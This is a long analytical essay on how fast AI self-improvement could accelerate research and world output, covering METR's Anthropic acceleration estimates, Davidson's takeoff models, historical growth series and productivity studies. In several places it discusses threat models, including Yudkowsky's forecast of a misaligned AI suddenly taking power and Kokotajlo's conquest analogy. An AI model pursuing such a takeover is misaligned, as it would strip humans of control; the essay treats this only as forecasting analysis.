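Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one. With a = 3 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 when half of the effect reaches the next system and 1.2 when 80% does. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by testing and adopting AI's ideas more efficiently, even if its models were no more capable.

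Burtsev claims that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. Near the threshold, a small gain grows each year at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the length of a development cycle. The rate passes smoothly through zero when R passes one. At the slow starting speed in his scenarios, with a six-month cycle, an R of 1.1 would take about 90 years to double a small gain. The reverse can also happen, because more money and researchers can produce rapid progress while R stays below one.

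His simulations compare several values of a. He chose the numbers for illustration and set the scale so that, without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years. The peak values of R follow from his formula.

| Research gain, a | Peak R | Years until human-level AI | Years from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
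| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the third case, R barely exceeds one and soon falls below it again, yet the wait for human-level AI shrinks by almost half. Progress would have looked much the same if R had peaked just below one. The threshold exists mathematically, but crossing it needn't cause a sudden jump. The pile behaves differently because its factor stays nearly the same for thousands of generations, whereas research in Burtsev's model gets harder within a few dozen generations. A new design could make progress easier and start another period of amplification.

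Laboratories can also cross the threshold together. If each of two laboratories has an internal R of 0.7 and gains 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined R is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could miss this effect.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed measurements so far come from Anthropic. In 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

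The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

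*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to its fast-growing spending on computing power. METR's finding about training compute is a partial answer to this objection, but companies also use chips for experiments and running AI assistants. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

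Anthropic's safety policy also uses twice the pace as its threshold for AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already reached this threshold, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the policy threshold is different from a feedback strength of one. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of research and then stop speeding it up. METR's finding is equally consistent with such a loop and with one that has just become self-sustaining.

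A more informative measure would be whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did. Anthropic's staff said they were about twelve times as productive with the newest internal model, twice the gain they had reported for its predecessor a few months earlier. A real doubling of research effort would pass Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about five points higher than its predecessor. However, METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

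### Davidson's estimate of the gap

In an earlier report, written in 2023 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used a compute-centric framework to estimate how long AI, with this feedback, would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He estimated that AI able to do 20% could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

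His model combines better algorithms and more hardware into "effective compute":

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson guessed that training AI for all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. In a simple calculation without AI feedback, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so going from 20% to all tasks takes eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to about twelve years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the economy then lowered it to five. The median fell to about three years once he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, including the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

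Davidson left out many delays in deploying AI, did not treat data as a separate input, and assumed that ability rises continuously with software research. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

Later work has revised several parts of this analysis, including Davidson's treatment of better software as equivalent to more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in large training runs. In their extreme example, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

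Other researchers question how much large numbers of AI workers could achieve at once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on parallel research could delay the feedback. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore treats the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from the amount of work AI does per chip.

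Some revisions make explosive growth more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research and from higher output to research spending. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Together, the revisions leave the length of the gap about as uncertain as before. Estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments are still inconclusive.

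### When output would not respond

AI could improve rapidly without changing world output if the feedback loop in AI research ran faster than firms could adopt the resulting products. In Burtsev's model, the length of a development cycle limits how fast a gain can grow, even with unlimited researchers. The table shows the shortest time in which a small gain could grow tenfold.

| R | Six-month cycle | Two-week cycle |
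|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12 years | 11 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 9 months | 3 weeks |

If cycles took six months, companies would often have time to sell one generation of AI before a much better one existed, as Christiano expects. If they took two weeks, a laboratory could have models far better than the ones it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Development of successive models may overlap, so a full cycle could be longer than the month or two between them. Still, models that a company keeps to itself can speed up its research while adding almost nothing to what other firms produce.

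AI progress might also accelerate only in narrow areas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They think an acceleration in these is more likely in the near term, mostly in work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check.

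An acceleration that stayed narrow could keep output on trend, but it would not give an AI system everything it needs for the takeover Yudkowsky describes, so his forecast also requires the narrow progress to broaden quickly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible because a system that optimises algorithms might discover a way for AI to learn new skills from very few examples.

If a shortage of computing power slows AI research, the economy has more time to respond to each generation of AI. But if the shortage mainly limits how many copies of a finished system can run, AI's abilities can rise well ahead of output. Burtsev models this second case as a limit on deployment that leaves R unchanged. A laboratory short of chips might also decide that its best models are more valuable for research than as products.

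A shortage of factories, houses and power stations would hold output back for longer. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* finds that with physical capital and technology fixed, even unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might therefore increase output by much less than a factor of two. But a fourfold rise within a decade would take growth far above trend, so a shortage of physical capital can't keep output on trend unless adoption is also very slow. In Davidson's extreme case, which resembles Yudkowsky's forecast, regulation blocks almost all economic use of AI until a misaligned system suddenly takes power.

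Output is also more likely to respond if the feedback loop needs a lot of new hardware. Higher output can pay for more chips, which make AI more capable and raise output again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that one company's revenue can fund the same process without much effect on GDP. But if progress required ever more chips and power stations, investment in them would eventually be large enough to show in world output. Political resistance could stop the expansion first. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

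The feedback could take much longer to appear in output figures if it ran on existing computers. The evidence that algorithmic advances depend on larger training runs counts against this, but only moderately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found advances of this kind because computing power was growing and they had little reason to look for ones that don't need larger runs. An AI system trying to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have a reason to look for them.

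## What the history of output and of single technologies shows

Measurements of feedback in AI research cover a few companies over a few years. The historical record is much longer, and both sides of the debate draw on it. People who expect a gradual takeoff point out that growth in world output has sped up before, mostly in stages. Yudkowsky points to inventions that appeared suddenly and to our own species, which has changed the world far more than its closest relatives.

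### Estimating output before statistics

Nobody measured world output before the twentieth century, so economists estimate it from other evidence. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to a series of such estimates covering two million years. The series builds on one by the economist Brad De Long, who joined standard estimates of modern output to older estimates of population. Hanson adjusted De Long's figures to match newer estimates of prehistoric population.

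Population can stand in for output because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so output grew mainly when population did. But we can learn very little from the early part of the series about whether people were getting richer. This table uses a common set of population estimates.

| Period | World population at start and end | Years to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | 4 to 14 million | about 3,900 |
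| 3000–1000 BC | 14 to 50 million | about 1,100 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1000 | 50 to 265 million | about 830 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | about 730 |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 million | about 380 |
| 1700–1820 | 610 million to 1 billion | about 170 |

World output now doubles about every twenty years, so growth has clearly accelerated over the long run, but the details are much less certain. If 2 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, the first doubling time in the table would be 2,500 years instead of 3,900. The early estimates are also centuries or millennia apart, so they would not show a burst of growth that lasted fifty years.

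### Steps, a curve or straight lines

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may have accelerated continuously or shifted from one steady rate to another. If it shifted between steady rates, it could do so again.

Hanson's series fits the second description well. He finds three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each of which multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early version of the work, Hanson put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years. A mode a hundred times as fast would double output in 55 days. A 300-fold increase takes about eight doublings, or some 120 years at the industrial pace. Hanson therefore tentatively suggests that a new mode with a doubling time of days could appear within a century. His 1998 note gave a wider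 range for the doubling time, from one month to four years.

The change would be sharper if the new mode could replace the old one than if it needed the old one. In Hanson's best fit, farming replaced hunting, while industry needed farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition. Suppose the next mode adds its output to the existing economy, as AI did in the earlier calculation of its share of output. World output then passes Christiano's doubling test only if the new mode grows less than about 3.2-fold a year, or doubles no faster than every seven months. Hanson's 1998 range includes doubling times on both sides of that limit, and a doubling time of 55 days is far too short to pass. So although Hanson argued for gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008, his pattern allows a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. But the pattern is based on only two transitions, one of them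 in prehistory.

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, treats the record as one accelerating curve. The simplest model of this kind makes the growth rate depend on output itself:

growth rate = a × Y^b

If b is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. At any earlier moment,

growth rate = 1/(b × years left until that date)

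With b = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. A smooth curve of this type passes the doubling test unless b exceeds 2, because the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^b years.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, presents a version with random shocks to assign probabilities to future paths. It gives a 50% chance that output becomes infinite before 2047, according to the discussion of that paper, and a 50% chance that yearly growth reaches 30% by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Infinite output is impossible, so the date is best read as a sign that growth cannot follow the curve forever.

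Recent growth has been much slower than this timetable implies. On a smooth curve with b = 0.5 that ends in 2047, output would already be growing by almost 10% a year in 2026, about three times the trend rate. Random shocks can explain some of the shortfall, and Roodman notes in his account for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But the projected date becomes less credible the longer growth stays near 3%.

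Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers a reason for the shortfall. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output fed more people, who produced more ideas and more output. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the link. This explains how growth could accelerate for millennia and then hold steady for 150 years, measured by output per person in the leading countries. The old acceleration is therefore weak evidence about growth under AI, unless AI restores the link by doing the work of additional people.

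That condition separates Roodman's curve from the forecast he tests it against. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman says it is reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, given what is known about population and about poorer countries catching up. The long record points to a different result mainly because it includes thousands of years when more output led to more people.

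The third reading uses better data over a shorter period. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) studies total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. Philippon finds that it grows by a steady amount each year, not by a steady percentage as economists usually assume. Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. As productivity rose, the same yearly gain shrank as a percentage, to about 1% after sixty years.

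He tests this on 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, using only past data to forecast productivity ten years ahead. The steady-percentage model's errors are 30 to 60% larger on average, and it does worse in every country. Even the fast growth of Taiwan and South Korea followed a nearly straight line. If the pattern continues, living standards will rise by larger and larger amounts, because firms also add capital, but the growth rate will fall towards zero.

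Philippon extends the line back to 1550 with British data and finds three breaks in its slope, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The yearly gain rose from zero to 0.1% of the 1930 level, then to 0.5%, and then to 4.2%. The early figures require assumptions that he calls "heroic", including constant hours of work. He also switches from British to American data in 1930, the date of the largest break, although a test on American data alone finds a break in 1933.

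If another break raised the yearly gain ninefold, as the one in 1930 did, American productivity growth would rise from about 0.8% a year on Philippon's line to about 7.5%. With the extra capital that firms would build in response, output per person would grow by at most about 11% a year. That would be enough for the year of 10% growth that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed, but well short of the 19% a year needed to double output in four years.

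| Reading | What happens without a new break | What a break would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's modes | Steady growth within the current mode | A new mode, perhaps doubling in days or months |
| Roodman's curve | Growth keeps accelerating | None needed, since growth becomes explosive by itself |
| Philippon's lines | Growth slowly falls towards zero | A larger yearly gain, at intervals of a century or more |

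The three readings disagree so widely because they give different weight to the last 150 years. They agree that the 3 to 4% trend is recent and that nothing in the longer record shows a force that pulls output back to it. Yudkowsky's remark that world output "wants to stay on a track" describes what happens when many separate changes average out, but at least twice a change has been broad enough to change the trend.

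None of the fitted curves includes Yudkowsky's ending, in which growth stays normal and then stops. Roodman comes closest in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He raises the possibility of an "implosion" in which the creative process behind growth gets out of control, "as in an AI dystopia", but he does not estimate it from past growth.

### Past output and the doubling test

Christiano's test can be applied to history by checking whether, before output first doubled in n years, it had already completed a doubling in 4n years or less. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) does this with estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from De Long's series. The industrial revolution passes the test. The two apparent exceptions date from the first millennia of farming.

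In the clearer case, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Even this case depends on rough figures. In the population table above, doubling times fall from about 3,900 to 1,100 years around 3000 BC, a factor of 3.6, just under the limit of four. Those figures average over longer periods, so they don't refute the finding, but modest revisions to the estimates could overturn it.

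The earlier case is more doubtful. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which is an exception only if output had not doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. Records from that time are too sparse to check this directly, so Kokotajlo reasons from the slow growth just before 10,000 BC. Output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required $1.8 billion, which would take 45,000 years at that pace. If growth had been speeding up, the doubling would have taken even longer. This makes an exception likely, and it fits the start of farming around 9000 BC.

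One doubling passes only narrowly. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The later doubling still passes because output had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. World output fell between 1100 and 1300, and the fast growth that followed was partly a recovery.

These results give moderate support to Christiano. Every acceleration since 3000 BC came after a slower doubling, and the most recent acceleration transformed the economy. But the record includes only a few independent accelerations. The one that probably doesn't fit this pattern is farming, which may be the best example of a new general way of producing things, though even that change took thousands of years.

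### Sudden jumps in single technologies

Single technologies provide many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new model reaches 800, it has made a hundred years' progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years. The investigation recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new result plainly departed from it.

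The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and 15 had a large one. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, but only ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the researchers, describes the ten: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile and a new class of superconductor.

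The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology generally. Even in this sample, large robust jumps made up only about 14% of the progress in an average trend. They were also concentrated in certain kinds of measurement.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
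| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else, including whole industries and society | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The *Great Eastern* shows why a technology's features jump more often than its usefulness does. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, could build a giant ship decades before there was much use for one. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, a jump equal to roughly 400 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

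Many of these trends also track records rather than totals. One extraordinary ship raises the record for ship size at once, but total shipping capacity hardly changes until owners have built many such ships. World output is a total, so a long list of broken records is weak evidence about whether it can jump. Grace suspects that jumps in narrow trends average out in broader ones, but she leaves the question open because a narrow trend can grow unnoticed for years and then overtake the broader one.

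Transatlantic travel is the clearest example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to around 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. People could have seen this coming by following the range of aircraft, but not from the crossing record alone.

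This example is the best historical model for Yudkowsky's second reason, that a general system could depart from the economy's trend once it no longer needed the other stages of production. AI's abilities could grow steadily but have little effect on the world until they overcome some obstacle. The example also suggests measuring those abilities directly instead of waiting for output to change. It is weaker as evidence about output, because airlines took decades to replace ships for most passengers.

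Jumps usually came with a sharp change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, for instance, the highest temperature at which superconductors worked rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace cautions that this pattern was a quick observation. If it holds for AI, a sudden gain in ability would more likely be the start of faster progress than an isolated gain.

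### Five disputed inventions

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky is asked for examples of sudden progress, and his list includes fission weapons, the Wright brothers' plane, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. He uses Bitcoin as an example elsewhere in the conversation. For each case, it matters both whether the technology improved suddenly and whether total output rose suddenly, and people often confuse these two questions.

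| Case | Did the technology jump? | Did total output jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Fission weapons | Yes in energy per weight; no clear gain in cost | No |
| The Wright brothers' plane | Yes in achieving powered flight; no in speed | No |
| AlphaGo | Disputed | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes, in the view of much of its field | No |
| Bitcoin | Yes in use and market value | No |

Fission weapons are the strongest case of a sudden jump in a single technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, and American productivity stayed on the same trend before and after 1945.

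Grace lists several features that may explain the jump. The bomb used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a minimum mass of material, and cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices to develop, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. The sudden rise in spending fits Christiano's view that leaps happen where investment has been low. But the project also shows that a government can create overwhelming military power within a few years with no earlier sign in output, and Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo worry about this kind of gap between power and output.

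Whether the Wright brothers' plane was a sudden jump depends on what one measures. Yudkowsky says that their earlier prototypes did not fly under power at all, rather than flying 80% slower. But the first plane flew only hundreds of feet, and flight speed records then rose fairly smoothly from 1903 to 1976, with one moderate jump in 1956. A machine can therefore cross a sharp threshold of ability and still need years of gradual improvement before it is useful, as Christiano expects of the first general AI systems.

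AlphaGo is harder to judge. Yudkowsky says it broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates the break. He would plot playing strength against research spending as well as time, to allow for DeepMind's larger team, but he admitted he had not checked the details. AI Impacts did not measure Go. In computer chess, it found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. It also found no jump of that size in image recognition when a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition in 2012, but this result is weak because the data covered only two years of earlier progress.

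AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, surprised specialists who had already seen its predecessor. Yudkowsky attributes the advance to DeepMind's rare skill at combining many known techniques. He says that neither program had much effect on the world by 2021, for the same reason as in his vaccine example. He says Bitcoin took off without a close predecessor and also barely affected other industries.

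Output stayed on trend in all five cases, even where the technology made thousands of years' worth of progress at once. This strongly supports the "on trend" half of Yudkowsky's forecast when the advance is narrow. It doesn't support the other half, the abrupt end, because people were still running the economy after each of these inventions.

### Electricity and computers

Electricity and computers are closer comparisons for AI, because almost every industry came to use them. Neither caused a sharp break in output when it arrived. Output per person in the leading countries has grown at a roughly constant rate over the 150 years that include both.

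Electricity did eventually raise productivity. Philippon connects the break around 1930 with the large-scale use of electric power and the internal combustion engine, decades after their invention. He cites the economic historians Paul David and Robert Gordon, who attribute the delay to firms' need for further inventions, such as better machinery that could use the new power. The break came during the Great Depression, a period Philippon describes as an economic disaster that coincided with a "technological miracle". Anyone watching output alone would have seen a slump.

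Computers had an even smaller visible effect. Philippon tested for a second break between 1890 and 2019 and found none. America's yearly productivity gain was 2.3% of the 1947 level before 1990 and 2.7% afterwards, a modest rise in the decades when computers and the internet spread. The percentage growth rate still fell, because productivity was already much higher by then.

These cases support economists who expect slow adoption to hold growth near its trend. A general technology can take decades to affect output, and its effect can be gradual. But people had to design, install and operate electrical equipment and computers, and they learned at a human pace. A general AI system could do some of that work itself. How long people took to reorganise their factories in the past therefore doesn't show how long they would take with capable AI systems to help.

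### Humans after chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example of escape is the human species. Human brains have nearly the same machinery as chimpanzee brains. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, but the same brains could later build nuclear power plants, which no ancestor had needed to do.

In the essay that Yudkowsky was criticising, Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless to an economy because evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, while other traits can change very fast, and the same is true of human technology. AI developers will aim at usefulness, so he expects it to rise smoothly.

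AI Impacts' results fit this reply. It found 4.6 jumps per trend in features that were not a product's main purpose, compared with 0.3 in measures of how well products did their main job, though the second figure comes from only six trends. Grace still lists whether deliberate effort to improve something makes jumps rarer as an open question.

Yudkowsky thinks the reply explains away the only example we have. If evolution could get from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to humans by adding fairly few genes, a small change in design can make a mind far more general. That remains true whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers might find a similar change. He grants that AI might take another route. In 2021 he thought training on huge datasets was producing systems with broad but shallow abilities, which could spread more gradually. But he says such systems would not make a more general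 design harder to find.

I find, in the exchange, two claims about different things.

Christiano's argument is about how fast usefulness rises when people aim for it, and Yudkowsky's is about which designs are possible, so both can be true. A very general design may exist, and developers may still build weaker, profitable versions on the way to it. The human case shows that such a design is possible but gives much less evidence about how developers would reach it.

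The timing can also be read in two ways. The hunting economy doubled only about once every 150,000 years on Hanson's ratios, and only about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, so general intelligence did not bring fast growth by itself. Yudkowsky replies that 10,000 years is very short on an evolutionary timescale. Christiano argues that human culture overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast, and that AI should likewise overtake human researchers at about their own pace. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory culture overtook evolution, but the record is too thin to date it.

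### European conquest before growth accelerated

Historians know much more about Kokotajlo's example because it involves people on both sides. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico in two years. Yet world output seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity, and its growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that many societies passed their point of no return long before world output accelerated.

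One objection is that output in Europe was already rising unusually fast. Population growth gives a rough check.

| Period | Britain, per year | Spain, per year | World, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Britain's growth rate nearly tripled after 1500, and even the earlier rate was high for a five-century period. Kokotajlo replied that world output had grown as fast in several single centuries before then, but he accepted that the objection weakens his precedent. The objection applies less to Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru while its population grew hardly faster than before. Philippon's series also shows no growth in British productivity until about 1650, more than a century after Cortés conquered Mexico.

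World output did respond a little. In one widely used series, it grew by about 0.1% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.27% a year from 1500 to 1700. The rate more than doubled, but the change was smaller than the margin of error in modern world statistics. Nobody at the time could have measured it, and the people of Mexico would have learned nothing useful from it if they had.

The conquests show that a group can gain decisive power over others while total output grows slowly. They are a poor guide to how fast this could happen under advanced AI, since they took two centuries and the conquerors depended on local allies, disease and ordinary trade. They fit Kokotajlo's forecast better than Yudkowsky's, because Europeans took control first and growth accelerated later, with no abrupt end to world output.

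### A record without general AI

Every machine in these records needed people to build it, run it or decide what it was for. The five disputed inventions, electricity and computers can therefore show how an economy absorbs a new tool, but not what happens when a machine can replace those people. Humans are the only general intelligence in the record, and nobody built them for a purpose, sold their services or could copy them onto more hardware.

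The record also cannot include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to extend it. Historians can study the fall of a society because people elsewhere survived to write about it. Humanity's long survival is some evidence that natural disasters that kill everyone are rare, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a danger that depends on a technology nobody has built before.

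## What experiments, firm studies and national accounts show for 2023 to 2026

Nobody has data on an economy in which general AI systems do most of the work. But millions of people now work with weaker systems, and economists can trace the gains from single tasks to firms to national output. So far the gains have shrunk at almost every stage. Programmers with the newest tools write many times as much code as before but release only about 30% more software, and world growth is still close to 3%.

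### Single tasks

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign access to AI. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) ran a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates include zero.

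METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

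Results for other kinds of work are also mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomised experiment from 2026, found that an AI assistant cut the time people with less education took to finish a task by about one minute, from 10.7 minutes. The assistant also closed much of the performance gap between them and more educated participants. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) tested edits to the design of a social media app. Product managers saved time on the simpler edits, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one.

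People report much larger gains when researchers ask them. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants in the 2025 experiment had overestimated their gains.

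### From code to finished software

Programming is the best field for tracing a gain beyond a single task, because online records show each stage of the work. Programmers group their changes into pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, and nearly all of the increase came after developers started using AI. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they adopted AI and then kept growing with use.

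The effect of AI itself is harder to estimate. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold rise. Two stricter methods give an average effect of only 14 to 18%, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The company was also unusually favourable for AI because it set no limits on spending and many of its programs were new. Developers gained about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

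The extra code created more work for reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth.

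Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers to compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Their estimates combine three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool |
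|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Recorded changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They explain this pattern with a model of weak links, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. They also give the previous stage a weight of about three quarters. With those values, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most

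(1 − 0.75)^(−1/3) = 1.59 times

if people at that stage worked no faster. The gain then shrinks again at each later stage. The model was fitted to the oldest tools, and newer ones do better than it predicts because they also help with the later stages. So the bottleneck may loosen as AI takes over reviewing and testing.

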